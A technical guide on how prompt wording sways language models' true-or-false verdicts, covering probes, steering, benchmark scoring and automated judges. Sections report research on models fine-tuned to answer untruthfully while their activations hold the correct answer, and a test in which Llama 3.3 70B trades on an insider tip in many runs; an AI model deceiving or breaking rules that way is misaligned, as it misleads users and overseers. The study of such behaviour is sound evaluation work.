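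The method takes about two to three times as long as an ordinary answer and requires access to the model's internals. For a one-word verdict, deleting the word from the prompt is simpler. Both approaches fail if the word matters to the claim.

### Choosing a wording on held-out claims

All these interventions involve choices, and someone who tries enough options can usually get the verdict they want. Suppose a claim's log-odds average −0.5 over all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single wording has about a 16% chance of giving "True". If 20 wordings vary independently, the chance that at least one gives "True" is 97%. If the average were 0.5 instead, the chance would be almost 100%. Finding a wording that gives "True" is almost equally likely in both cases, so it is almost no evidence of which way the model leans, let alone of whether the claim is true.

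The choice has to rest on other claims with known answers:

1. Collect labelled true and false claims similar to the one in question, and set that claim aside.
2. Divide them into two groups, keeping different versions of the same fact together.
3. Use one group to choose the wording, examples and threshold by balanced accuracy. AUROC can help to compare wordings and examples, but not thresholds.
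4. Measure the hit and false-alarm rates of the chosen version on the other group.
5. Run the original claim with that version and keep the verdict, whatever it is.

The separate group in step 4 matters because the best result in a search is partly luck. If 20 wordings all have a true accuracy of 80%, the best of them will score about 87% on a sample of 100 claims, assuming their errors are independent. On new claims, that wording would score about 80%. Bhatt and Ivanova likewise measured accuracy only on questions they had not used to fit the correction.

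The held-out group also has to be large enough to compare the prompts reliably. With 100 true and 100 false claims, the balanced accuracies of 0.75 and 0.70 in the earlier example each have a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference could be due to chance. Running both prompts on the same claims makes the comparison more precise, because the user can count how many claims each prompt gets right that the other gets wrong.

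If there are no labelled claims, the user can choose a set of wordings in advance and average the results. Someone who has already tried several wordings on the claim being tested should report the log-odds from all of them, including those that gave a verdict they didn't want.

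## Checking the verdict against other measures of what the model represents

Even with a well-chosen wording, it is unclear what the probability of "True", or P(True), measures. It may reflect what the model represents about the claim, so that P(True) is high when the information the network learned about the subject in training supports the claim. Or it may reflect only how the model answers this particular question.

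The first view explains why P(True) separates true claims from false ones, and why Kadavath and colleagues' larger models did this better. The second explains why merely swapping the answer letters can change the probability. To find out which view fits a given verdict, the user needs a measure that doesn't depend on the model's true-or-false answer. They can examine the model's internal activations or compare the probability of the claim itself with that of its contrary.

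### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes for each token at each layer. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect true and false claims with known labels.
2. Run them through the model and save the activations h at one layer and one token, often the last token of the claim.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which gives the probability that the claim is true as σ(w · h + b), where σ is the sigmoid function.
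4. Test the probe on new claims, and compare its accuracy, AUROC and calibration with those of P(True) on the same claims.

Researchers call w a truth direction, because moving the activations along it raises the probe's probability.

The answer's log-odds, (w(True) − w(False)) · h at the last layer, are likewise a weighted sum of activations. The answer's weights come from training the model to write text, while the probe's come from labels that a person supplied. A probe can therefore pick up information that the model represents but doesn't use in its answer, or something that merely correlates with truth in the claims used to train the probe.

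### When the probe and the answer disagree

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared linear probes with answer probabilities in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used the datasets BoolQ, SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false assertions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and dataset | Answer | Probe | Both combined |
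|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| GPT-J, BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT2-XL, SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-J, SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| GPT2-XL, CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| GPT-J, CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate every time, but the large gaps on CREAK are hard to interpret. The models' answers there were barely better than chance, and accuracy alone can't show whether the models ranked the claims badly or leaned heavily towards one answer. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and think better prompts would probably change the results, especially on CREAK.

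The probe also had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

They then sorted the disagreements by how much probability each method gave to the correct option:

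| Answer's probability for the correct option | Probe's probability for it | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | Confabulation |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Above 2/3 | Heterogeneity |
| Above 2/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | Heterogeneity |
| Below 1/3 | Above 2/3 | "Deception" |
| Above 2/3 | Below 1/3 | Probe error |

In confabulation, the model's answer is confidently wrong and the probe has low confidence, so the probe's advantage is better calibration. In heterogeneity, the two methods do well on different questions. "Deception" is the only category in which the probe is right and the model is wrong, both with high confidence. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier work and don't claim that the models had any intent.

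Most disagreements between the model's answers and the probe were confabulation or heterogeneity. On BoolQ and SciQ, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe made many errors there too.

The threshold for "deception" is also low. In the paper's illustration, the model is asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe gives "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct. This counts as a confident contradiction, but the answer's margin is only 1.25, so a different prompt might change the answer and remove the contradiction.

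The last column of the first table comes from a weighted average of the two probabilities, with the weight chosen using 500 separate examples. The gains on SciQ show that the answers contained usable information the probe's output lacked. This is evidence against treating the probe as the model's real opinion and the answer as a distorted copy of it.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

Stronger evidence for hidden information comes from models trained to make errors. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 versions. Each version learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for instance, the answer for Bob was "True" only if the first digit of the sum was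 one too high.

They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the model's answer matches the correct answer, so a probe could learn to predict either. The two differ on Bob's prompts, so the test shows which one the probe learned to predict.

Mallen and colleagues found that the model's activations still held the information needed for a correct answer while the model wrote a wrong one. Their best probe compared the activations after adding the token for true with those after adding the token for false, and it closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. When they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it closed 75% of the gap and reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.87 in the truthful context.

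The results depended heavily on which layer was probed. Probes on middle layers usually followed the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A late-layer probe may therefore agree with the verdict only because it has detected what the model is about to write. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer whose probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance on the type of question it was trained on. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, and chance is 0.50, the threshold is 0.88.

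They also used the probes to build an anomaly detector. It learned the normal pattern of the probes' log-odds across all layers from Alice's easy questions, then flagged unusual patterns. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without training on any examples of untruthful behaviour.

These models show that an answer can differ from what the model represents internally, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Their fine-tuning changed relatively few parameters, and the probes recovered less of that internal information when Mallen and colleagues retrained the whole network or mixed many prompt templates.

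In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge in three open-weight models that had not been trained to give wrong answers. They defined a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, two correct and five incorrect answers form ten pairs, so a score that ranks the correct answer higher in eight of them gives a knowledge of 0.8. Scores from internal activations gave higher knowledge values than scores from token probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. For some questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

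That finding concerns open questions, where the model must produce the answer. A true-or-false claim already supplies a candidate answer, which removes part of the difficulty. The internal score also came from a classifier trained on labelled answers, so the comparison may be unfair for the same reason as Liu and colleagues'.

### A third value

Both P(True) and an ordinary probe score every claim on a scale from false to true. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third value, "neither", for claims about which the model has no information. They tested 16 open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and words. For the "neither" statements, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

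Their prompt offered six numbered options, and they converted the token probabilities into labels as follows:

- Option 1 counts as true.
- Option 2 counts as false.
- Options 3 and 4 together count as neither.
- Options 5 and 6, and every token outside the list, count as an abstention.

Suppose the first four options get 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The probabilities are then 0.35 for true, 0.25 for false and 0.25 for neither, with 0.15 left for abstention. A calculation over the first two options alone would give a P(True) of 0.58, which would not show that the other options held 0.40 of the probability.

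Even with this mapping, the models tended to overuse one label, and small changes to the instructions sometimes had a large effect on performance. But ordinary probes confidently labelled many of the invented statements true or false, and in some settings they did worse than the prompt.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained separate probes for true, false and neither, using every token of the statement, and combined their outputs. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the combined probe scored between 0.79 and 0.96 on the kind of statement it had trained on, and between 0.62 and 0.90 on the other kinds. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, so evidence against "true" isn't necessarily evidence for "false".

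The invented names are only a stand-in for missing information. The probe may partly detect that a name looks unfamiliar, and it might not recognise a claim that is too vague to be true or false.

### Probes also depend on wording

If a probe detected a stable representation of whether a claim is true, rewording the claim should hardly affect the probe's output. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* with ten models and four datasets. They added typos and stray punctuation to the claims, rearranged them into unusual word orders, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each altered claim was to the model using perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token.

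They trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance couldn't come simply from applying an old probe to new text. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of simple factual statements, P(True), a linear probe and a non-linear probe all began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. P(True) fell fastest, with a standardised slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one. The decline was just as steep on exam questions that the model normally answered correctly.

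The probes were steadier than the answer in that comparison, but changes in wording still affected them substantially. Some of the decline may be legitimate, because a typo in a name can make a claim unclear and machine translation can change its meaning. Haller and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their alterations are unlike anything users write. Negation, a more natural edit, barely affected the non-linear probe when they trained it on negated statements.

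A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail badly on negated ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained one on claims like "The city of Paris is in France" in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was almost perfect on these from layer 4. But on claims like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every true claim below the false ones. By the middle layers, it worked on both forms. The early layers apparently encode whether the city and country match, and later layers combine this with the word "not".

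Truth directions also emerged later for arithmetic and claims that require counting than for simple facts. Adding an instruction to assess correctness changed the directions and could make a probe transfer better between factual tasks. So asking about correctness can affect the activations as well as the final answer. A user who compares P(True) after a question with a probe on the bare claim changes both the measure and the text.

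Irrelevant context creates a similar problem. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before a hypothesis and compared probes with the rescaled probabilities of the tokens "correct" and "incorrect". On science questions, a logistic-regression probe in Llama 2 7B was 93% accurate, compared with 80% for the answer tokens. Yet for both measures, an unrelated premise typically moved the probability about 90% as much as a relevant one. Training the probe on examples with relevant premises raised its accuracy to 96% and reduced the effect of an unrelated premise to 58% of that of a relevant one.

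### Changing the activations

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. To test that, researchers change the activations along the truth direction θ while the model processes the text:

h(new) = h + αθ

Researchers then check whether the answer changes. Yu and colleagues intervened using cones, which are sets of several directions, instead of a single direction. They found that this reliably flipped "Yes" and "No" answers to factual statements and largely preserved unrelated behaviour.

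A flip proves that the intervention can control the answer. It doesn't prove that the direction represents truth, and a simple case at the last layer shows why. There the new log-odds are

m(new) = m + α(w(True) − w(False)) · θ

If the product on the right is 0.5 per unit of α, any α above 4 turns a verdict with m = −2 into "True", whether or not the claim is true. A direction that represents only the output "True", and not the truth of the claim, would therefore pass this test. In earlier layers the effect is less direct, but the direction could still represent only the output.

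Reversing the question can help show whether a direction represents truth. If it does, moving towards "true" should make "Yes" more likely for "Is this claim true?" and less likely for "Is this claim false?" If "Yes" becomes more likely for both, the direction controls agreement or the answer word.

A second safeguard is to measure tokens that the intervention should leave alone. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this without asking any question. They stopped a statement before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", moved the activations in both directions, and measured the log-probability of "Latvia" and of a random continuation with the same number of tokens. The effect specific to truth is

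(Δ⁺(correct) − Δ⁻(correct)) − (Δ⁺(random) − Δ⁻(random))

where Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes in log-probability after moving towards and away from "true". If the two movements change "Latvia" by 0.6 and −0.4, and the random continuation by 0.3 and −0.1, the effect is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is a general disturbance of the output.

At the higher of two steering strengths, this effect was statistically significant in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset for their own probe, and in 24 for a simple probe that uses the difference between the average true and false activations. It was also significant in 40 for an older two-direction probe, even though that probe was much worse at classifying statements. How strongly a direction affects the output is therefore a poor guide to how well it identifies true claims, and both need testing. The effects were shifts in log-probability, and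 many may have been too small to change what the model wrote.

Schouten and colleagues ran a subtler test in Llama 2 13B by moving the activations of a premise and measuring the effect on related hypotheses. Moving an affirmed premise towards "false" lowered the probe's probability for hypotheses that followed from it, by about ten percentage points at most, and raised it for hypotheses that the premise contradicted. A direction that only controlled the word "Yes" would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the result is better evidence that the model uses the direction to draw inferences. The effect was modest, which suggests that the model also uses information other than the premise's position along this direction.

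### Comparing claims without asking

The other way to avoid the question is to compare the probability of the claim with that of its contrary. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the logprobs of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

ln P(sentence) = Σ ln P(t(i) | t(1), …, t(i−1))

If "Kilimanjaro is taller than Mont Blanc" has a log-probability of −21.0 and "Mont Blanc is taller than Kilimanjaro" has −22.5, the difference is 1.5 in favour of the first. This comparison requires only the logprobs of the input tokens, not answer labels or a probe.

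Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested models' knowledge of language, such as which of two sentences is grammatical. Comparing probabilities directly generally worked better than asking the model for a judgement. They conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

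Kauf and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility in Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, found that log-probabilities distinguished plausible sentences ("the actor won the award") from less plausible ones ("the actor won the battle") more reliably than simple prompts did. This held for both base and instruction-tuned models, although instruction tuning sometimes made log-probabilities less sensitive to plausibility. But plausible sentences can be false, and a model may assign a higher probability to a popular misconception than to its correction.

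The main weakness is that common wording gets a higher probability whether or not it is true. In this invented example, a model completes "The capital of Australia is" and a neutral text, "The name of the city is":

| Completion | After the claim | After the neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | −1.8 | −9.0 |
| Sydney | −1.2 | −6.5 |
| Difference | −0.6 | −2.5 |

The raw comparison favours Sydney by 0.6, but Sydney has an advantage of 2.5 in the neutral text because people write about it more. Subtracting that advantage gives −0.6 − (−2.5) = 1.9 in favour of Canberra. This is Holtzman and colleagues' correction in logarithmic form, and it depends on the neutral text not hinting at either city.

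A contrary that uses the same words is better where possible, as in the mountain example. Even then, people may mention one mountain first more often than the other. Adding "not" is worse because it changes the sentence's length and people rarely write negated statements without a reason.

### What to conclude from the comparison

Agreement between two measures is informative only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose P(True) and a probe are each right on 80% of claims. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of claims and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, their verdict has a 94% chance of being right. If they always fail on the same claims, agreement adds nothing to the 80%. Users can check this by running both on labelled claims of the same kind, including negated ones, and counting how often they are right when they agree.

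With that check done, these rules cover the main cases:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The measures agree, with wide margins | The verdict probably doesn't depend on how the question was asked. It can still be wrong if the training text was. |
| All are close to a tie | Treat the verdict as undecided. |
| The answer is confident and the probe is unsure | Lower the confidence in the verdict, but don't reverse it. |
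| The answer is unsure and the probe is confident | Suspect the question. Clarify it and test other wordings, and use the probe's verdict only if it was more accurate on the labelled claims. |
| Only the likelihood comparison differs | Suspect the frequency of the wording, and repeat the comparison with the same words in both sentences. |
| The answer and the probe confidently contradict each other | Check the answer position, the question's polarity and the probe's layer. If the contradiction remains, follow the measure that was more accurate in such cases on the labelled claims, or leave the verdict undecided. |

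If the provider doesn't give access to activations or input logprobs, Huang's free-text check can replace the probe, but it shows only how the model responds when asked.

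## Using wording tests in benchmarks and automated judges

A benchmark reduces thousands of verdicts to one score, such as 82% accuracy. Automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs, also produce large numbers of verdicts. Both usually rely on a single wording of the question. If that wording pushes many verdicts the same way, the score changes too, and two models may swap places in a ranking.

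### Scoring by probability or by generated text

There are two common ways to score a true-or-false question. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the permitted answers and marks the question correct if the right answer is more probable. Generation scoring lets the model write a reply and looks for the right answer in it.

Generation scoring and likelihood scoring differ when replies contain no verdict. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies say neither "True" nor "False". Generation scoring marks all 100 as wrong. Likelihood scoring still picks an answer for each, and if 60 of those picks are right, its score is six percentage points higher.

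A well-known case dates from 2023, when Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on a public leaderboard than in its developers' own paper, although both figures were for MMLU. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the evaluation code. The benchmark's original program compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM, a program from Stanford, had the model generate an answer and accepted only the right letter. The leaderboard used a third program, EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which at the time compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of a letter and its text. Four of the eight models that Hugging Face ran through all three programs show what happened:

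| Model | Letters compared | Letter generated | Full answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA 65B scored at least six points higher than Falcon 40B under two of the programs and four points lower under the third. The order of the two smaller models also reversed.

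The large gap was between comparing the likelihoods of the answer letters and scoring the full text of each answer. Comparing letters and generating a letter gave results within 2.4 points of each other, probably because every prompt included five worked examples that showed the model how to answer. A full-text score also depends on how long each answer is and how rare its wording is. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a twelve-token answer has a log-probability of −8.3, while a four-token answer has −2.8. The prompts also differed slightly between programs, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap.

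EleutherAI's harness later adopted the letter comparison, but scores from different sources remained hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes model developers for reporting MMLU results from non-standard prompts.

Current tools offer both methods. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* describes one task type that computes the log-probability of each answer choice and another that generates text until a stopping point. *Creating Loglikelihood Tasks*, from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains how to set up the first type in the company's own evaluation software. EleutherAI's *your first task* gives a yes-or-no example, BoolQ, with the choices "no" and "yes". Scoring only those two strings leaves out other spellings and the remaining probability.

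A user can also switch a harness task to generated answers by adding "@generate" to its name, according to EleutherAI's *LM Evaluation Harness*. A benchmark's name therefore doesn't show how it was scored. True-or-false answers avoid the length problem because each is a single short word. But GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs, so any comparison that includes it has to use generated text for every model.

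### Judges that contradict themselves

An automated judge often answers a yes-or-no question about another model's output, such as whether it is toxic. To test how the wording affects such judges, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 models each question in a positive and a negative form. The tasks were:

- Truthfulness: is an answer to a question truthful, or not truthful? (1,000 items)
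- Jailbreak detection: did a response give concrete guidance towards a prohibited goal, or avoid giving it? (300 items)
- Toxicity: is a text toxic, or non-toxic? (1,000 items)
- Grammar: is a sentence grammatically correct, or incorrect? (1,000 items)

The judges reasoned step by step before answering. Hwang and colleagues counted a contradiction whenever a judge said "yes" to both forms or "no" to both. The average in this table gives the four tasks equal weight:

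| Judge | Average contradiction rate | Highest rate on one task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | 91.6% (grammar) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% (jailbreak) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0% | 11.9% (truthfulness) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | 15.5% (truthfulness) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.7% | 67.0% (truthfulness) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | 84.7% (truthfulness) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.7% | 32.7% (jailbreak) |
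| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | 70.9% (toxicity) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.2% | 10.5% (truthfulness) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | 11.0% (jailbreak) |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 10.2% (jailbreak) |
| o4-mini | 7.6% | 11.7% (jailbreak) |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.7% | 6.8% (grammar) |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | 10.7% (jailbreak) |

Larger judges were generally more consistent, but not always. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items, while the smaller 7B version did so on 5.7%. The 14B version contradicted itself on only 4.3% of the grammar items, so a judge needs testing on the task it will perform.

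Every contradiction contains at least one error, so GPT-5 mini's contradiction rate of 5.7% means it was wrong at least 2.8% of the time, averaged over the two forms. Calculating this lower limit requires no labelled answers, so the paired test is useful even where nobody knows the truth.

Hwang and colleagues also measured each judge's lean, defined as the share of "yes" answers minus 50%. The lean equals half the difference between the share of double yeses and the share of double noes, so a judge can contradict itself often and still have a small lean. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on most items, but its lean was only +0.2 points because its double yeses and double noes nearly cancelled. GPT-5's lean was also small, at −1.4 points, but combined with its contradiction rates it implies that about four in five of its contradictions were double noes.

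Random variation explains little of this. When GPT-5 mini judged the same prompts three times, its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items. But the test had no baseline of neutral paraphrases, so part of the 5.7% might come from rewording in general rather than negation. The negative questions may also have confused some judges, since "No" in reply to "Is the answer not truthful?" could mean "No, it isn't truthful".

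The written reasons suggest that grammar alone doesn't explain some of the contradictions. GPT-5 judged a response to a request for a video game glorifying violence against civilians. It said the response gave concrete guidance, citing the specific design elements, and also that the response avoided concrete guidance, because the description was generic. Token probabilities might have shown whether this was a close call, but Hwang and colleagues recorded the verdicts without them. Their newest judges date from August 2025, so current judges may be more consistent.

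### Questions about legal meaning

Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge, has asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of disputed words, including "landscaping" in a contractor's insurance policy. *Prompting from the bench*, the study that compared nine versions of each question, tested this practice with 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes.

In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of dispute and model, the model answered "covered" to at least one version of the question and "not covered" to at least one other. With the plain yes-or-no version, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

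The figure of 2,061 understates how informative the models are. A model that leans towards "no" will automatically give both verdicts when some versions reverse the meaning of "no", even if its log-odds still distinguish strong claims from weak ones. Some versions, such as asking whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, were also hard to follow, and the study had no data on how consistently people answer them. But even without the four most disruptive versions, only about a third of the combinations were unanimous.

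The study then compared the models' probabilities with the answers of more than 1,300 people, about 30 per dispute. It measured how much of the variation in human opinion the difference between P(covered) and P(not covered) could explain. This difference explained the most for GPT-4, 60% with the plain question, followed by 52% for an instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters. For GPT-4, it explained as little as 7% with another version of the question.

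Even with a threshold fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority in only 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint, and her policy covered water from an "internal source". GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 85 percentage points higher than "not covered", but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

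These results come from an early version of GPT-4 and from open-weight models without reasoning. According to *Prompting from the bench*, a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording but still not closely correlated with human judgement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports more favourable results from 25 questions about what is reasonable. Models' and people's answers tended to align, although the models' answers varied less. One statistical test still found a significant difference on 19 of the questions, and the difference was extreme on four of those. A model can therefore give a typical human answer without reproducing how much people disagree, so its token probabilities are a poor substitute for a survey.

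### Misalignment evaluations

Wording tests also matter for evaluations of whether a model lies, flatters or breaks rules. A small 2026 experiment applied 26 kinds of rewording to prompts from three such evaluations, covering honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It tested 14 models of widely differing capability and used other models as judges.

The experiment found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its sensitivity to rewording. Changes in tone or framing didn't have consistently larger effects than typos and formatting. In almost all the models, sycophancy varied more between wordings than between repeated runs of one wording, but rewording didn't consistently raise or lower it. The main exception was presenting the situation as hypothetical, which increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. A few weak Llama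 models accounted for much of that pattern.

This null result on capability is weak evidence because the experiment used only two or three original prompts per evaluation and four runs of each rewording, and many scores were already close to 0 or 1. The experiment can't rule out a moderate relationship, and the judges' sensitivity to wording would have added noise.

A separate experiment used more runs, with 300 for each version of a scenario in which the model works as a stock trader and receives an inside tip. Llama 3.3 70B traded on the tip in 43% of runs when its employer was called "Meridian Partners" and in 88% when it was called "Phoenix Asset Management". GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every version, though a count of violations doesn't show how close they came to trading.

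### A reporting template

A published score is easier to interpret if it comes with the following entries. The right-hand column describes an invented benchmark of 500 true and 500 false claims.

| Entry | What to give | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording set | The full text of every wording, and the scoring method | Twelve wordings, likelihood scoring |
| Mean log-odds per item | The average m over all wordings, in a data file | 2.3 for the first claim |
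| Spread over wordings | The range and standard deviation of accuracy, and the typical standard deviation of m within an item | 78% to 85%, 2.0 points; 0.8 |
| Flip rate | The share of items whose verdict changes at least once, and the share that changes between two random wordings | 15%; 6% |
| Share near a tie | Items with a mean log-odds between −1 and 1 | 12% |
| Leftover mass | The probability outside both answers, as a median and a maximum | 0.5%; 9% |
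| Model version and date | The exact model identifier, settings and date of the run | A dated version, no reasoning, 1 October 2026 |

The sign of m has to be changed for reversed questions before averaging. The share of items that flip at least once can only grow as wordings are added, so 15% over twelve wordings isn't comparable with 15% over three. The rate at which two randomly chosen wordings give different verdicts doesn't systematically increase with the size of the set. When an interface returns no logprobs, the share of "True" verdicts over all wordings and repeated runs can replace the log-odds.

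### What a two-point lead is worth

With its usual wording, the model in the example scores 82%. Its accuracies under the twelve wordings are 78, 79, 80, 81, 81, 82, 82, 82, 83, 83, 84 and 85%, with a mean of 81.7%. Of the 1,000 claims, the model gets 740 right under every wording and 110 wrong under every wording. Its answers to the other 150 change with the wording, and it gets 110 of those right under the best wording and 40 under the worst.

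If the flips on different claims were unrelated, the standard deviation between wordings would be about half a point. The actual figure of 2.0 points means some wordings push the answers to many claims in the same direction, so their hit and false-alarm rates are worth checking for a shift in the criterion.

A second model scores 80% with the usual wording, two points behind the first. If its accuracy varies across wordings as much as the first model's, and independently of it, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.0 = 2.8 points. Even if the two models were equally accurate on average, one would lead by two points or more in about half of all wordings.

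Running both models on the same twelve wordings gives a better comparison, because the effect of any wording that is hard for both cancels out. For example, if the first model's leads are 2, 3, −1, 1, 4, 0, −2, 2, 1, 3, −1 and 0 points, it is ahead on seven wordings, behind on three and level on two, and its average lead is 1.0 point.

The next step is a confidence interval. Twelve wordings of 1,000 claims produce 12,000 verdicts, and treating them as independent would put the first model's accuracy at 81.7% ± 0.7 points. That interval is far too narrow, because the twelve verdicts on one claim are mostly the same. The wordings are nested within items, so the calculation has to start with one number per item:

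1. For each item, calculate the share of wordings that the model got right.
2. Calculate the standard deviation s of these shares over all n items.
3. Divide s by √n to get the standard error, and multiply by 1.96 for a 95% interval.

In the example, s is about 0.35 if the flipping claims range evenly from rarely right to usually right. The standard error is 0.35 / √1,000, or 1.1 points, and the interval runs from 79.5% to 83.8%.

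This is enough if every item has its own set of paraphrases. When all the items share the same k wordings, as here, the choice of wordings adds uncertainty of its own:

SE = √(s² / n + v² / k)

where v is the standard deviation of accuracy between wordings. With v = 2.0 points and k = 12, the standard error rises to about 1.25 points and the interval widens to between 79.2% and 84.1%. (With so few wordings, the exact multiplier is slightly above 1.96.)

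The same formula works for the lead when applied to the difference between the models on each item in each wording. The twelve leads have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If s is again 0.35, the standard error is 1.2 points and the interval for the lead runs from −1.4 to 3.4 points, so the benchmark can't establish which model is better.

Adding more wordings would hardly narrow the interval, which would still be ± 2.2 points with an unlimited number. Narrowing it much further requires more claims.

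### Cost and unnatural prompts

Testing twelve wordings on every item takes twelve times as many calls as testing one, but an evaluator can get most of the benefit with fewer. Assigning each item one wording at random takes no extra calls and stops the score from depending on a single prompt. Running the remaining eleven wordings on a random 200 items then estimates the flip rate with a standard error of about 2.5 points. For the invented benchmark, the two steps together take 3,200 calls instead of 12,000.

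The saving matters less for one-word verdicts, which are cheap anyway. The final run of the 26-rewording experiment cost about $80, although it used few original prompts. The objection is stronger for evaluations in which a model works through a long task with tools, because a single run can be expensive. Evaluators may be able to afford only a few wordings on a subset of those tasks, and they should then report the resulting wider interval.

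Another objection is that the tests use prompts nobody would write. Hwang and colleagues concede that real judging systems don't always contain such tightly matched pairs, and defend their pairs as a diagnostic stress test. That defence is reasonable as long as benchmarks calculate the main spread from wordings a competent user might plausibly choose, and report results for double negatives and similar constructions separately. Natural changes can also affect results, as the three MMLU programs showed.

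Whether unusual wordings matter also depends on who writes the prompt. In a legal dispute, either side could try many wordings and present the one whose answer favours it, a practice that *Prompting from the bench* calls "prompt shopping". A test limited to typical wordings would understate that risk.

The objection is strongest for a judge that always uses the same prompt. If a company's toxicity filter never changes its question, the mistakes it would make with eleven other wordings don't affect its results. Testing the actual prompt on a few hundred labelled texts will show more about how well the filter works. The paired question is still an easy way to find doubtful cases, since the company can send any text that gets contradictory verdicts to a person. In a public ranking, no prompt is clearly the right one, so a lead that depends on the choice of prompt shouldn't decide which model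 ranks first.
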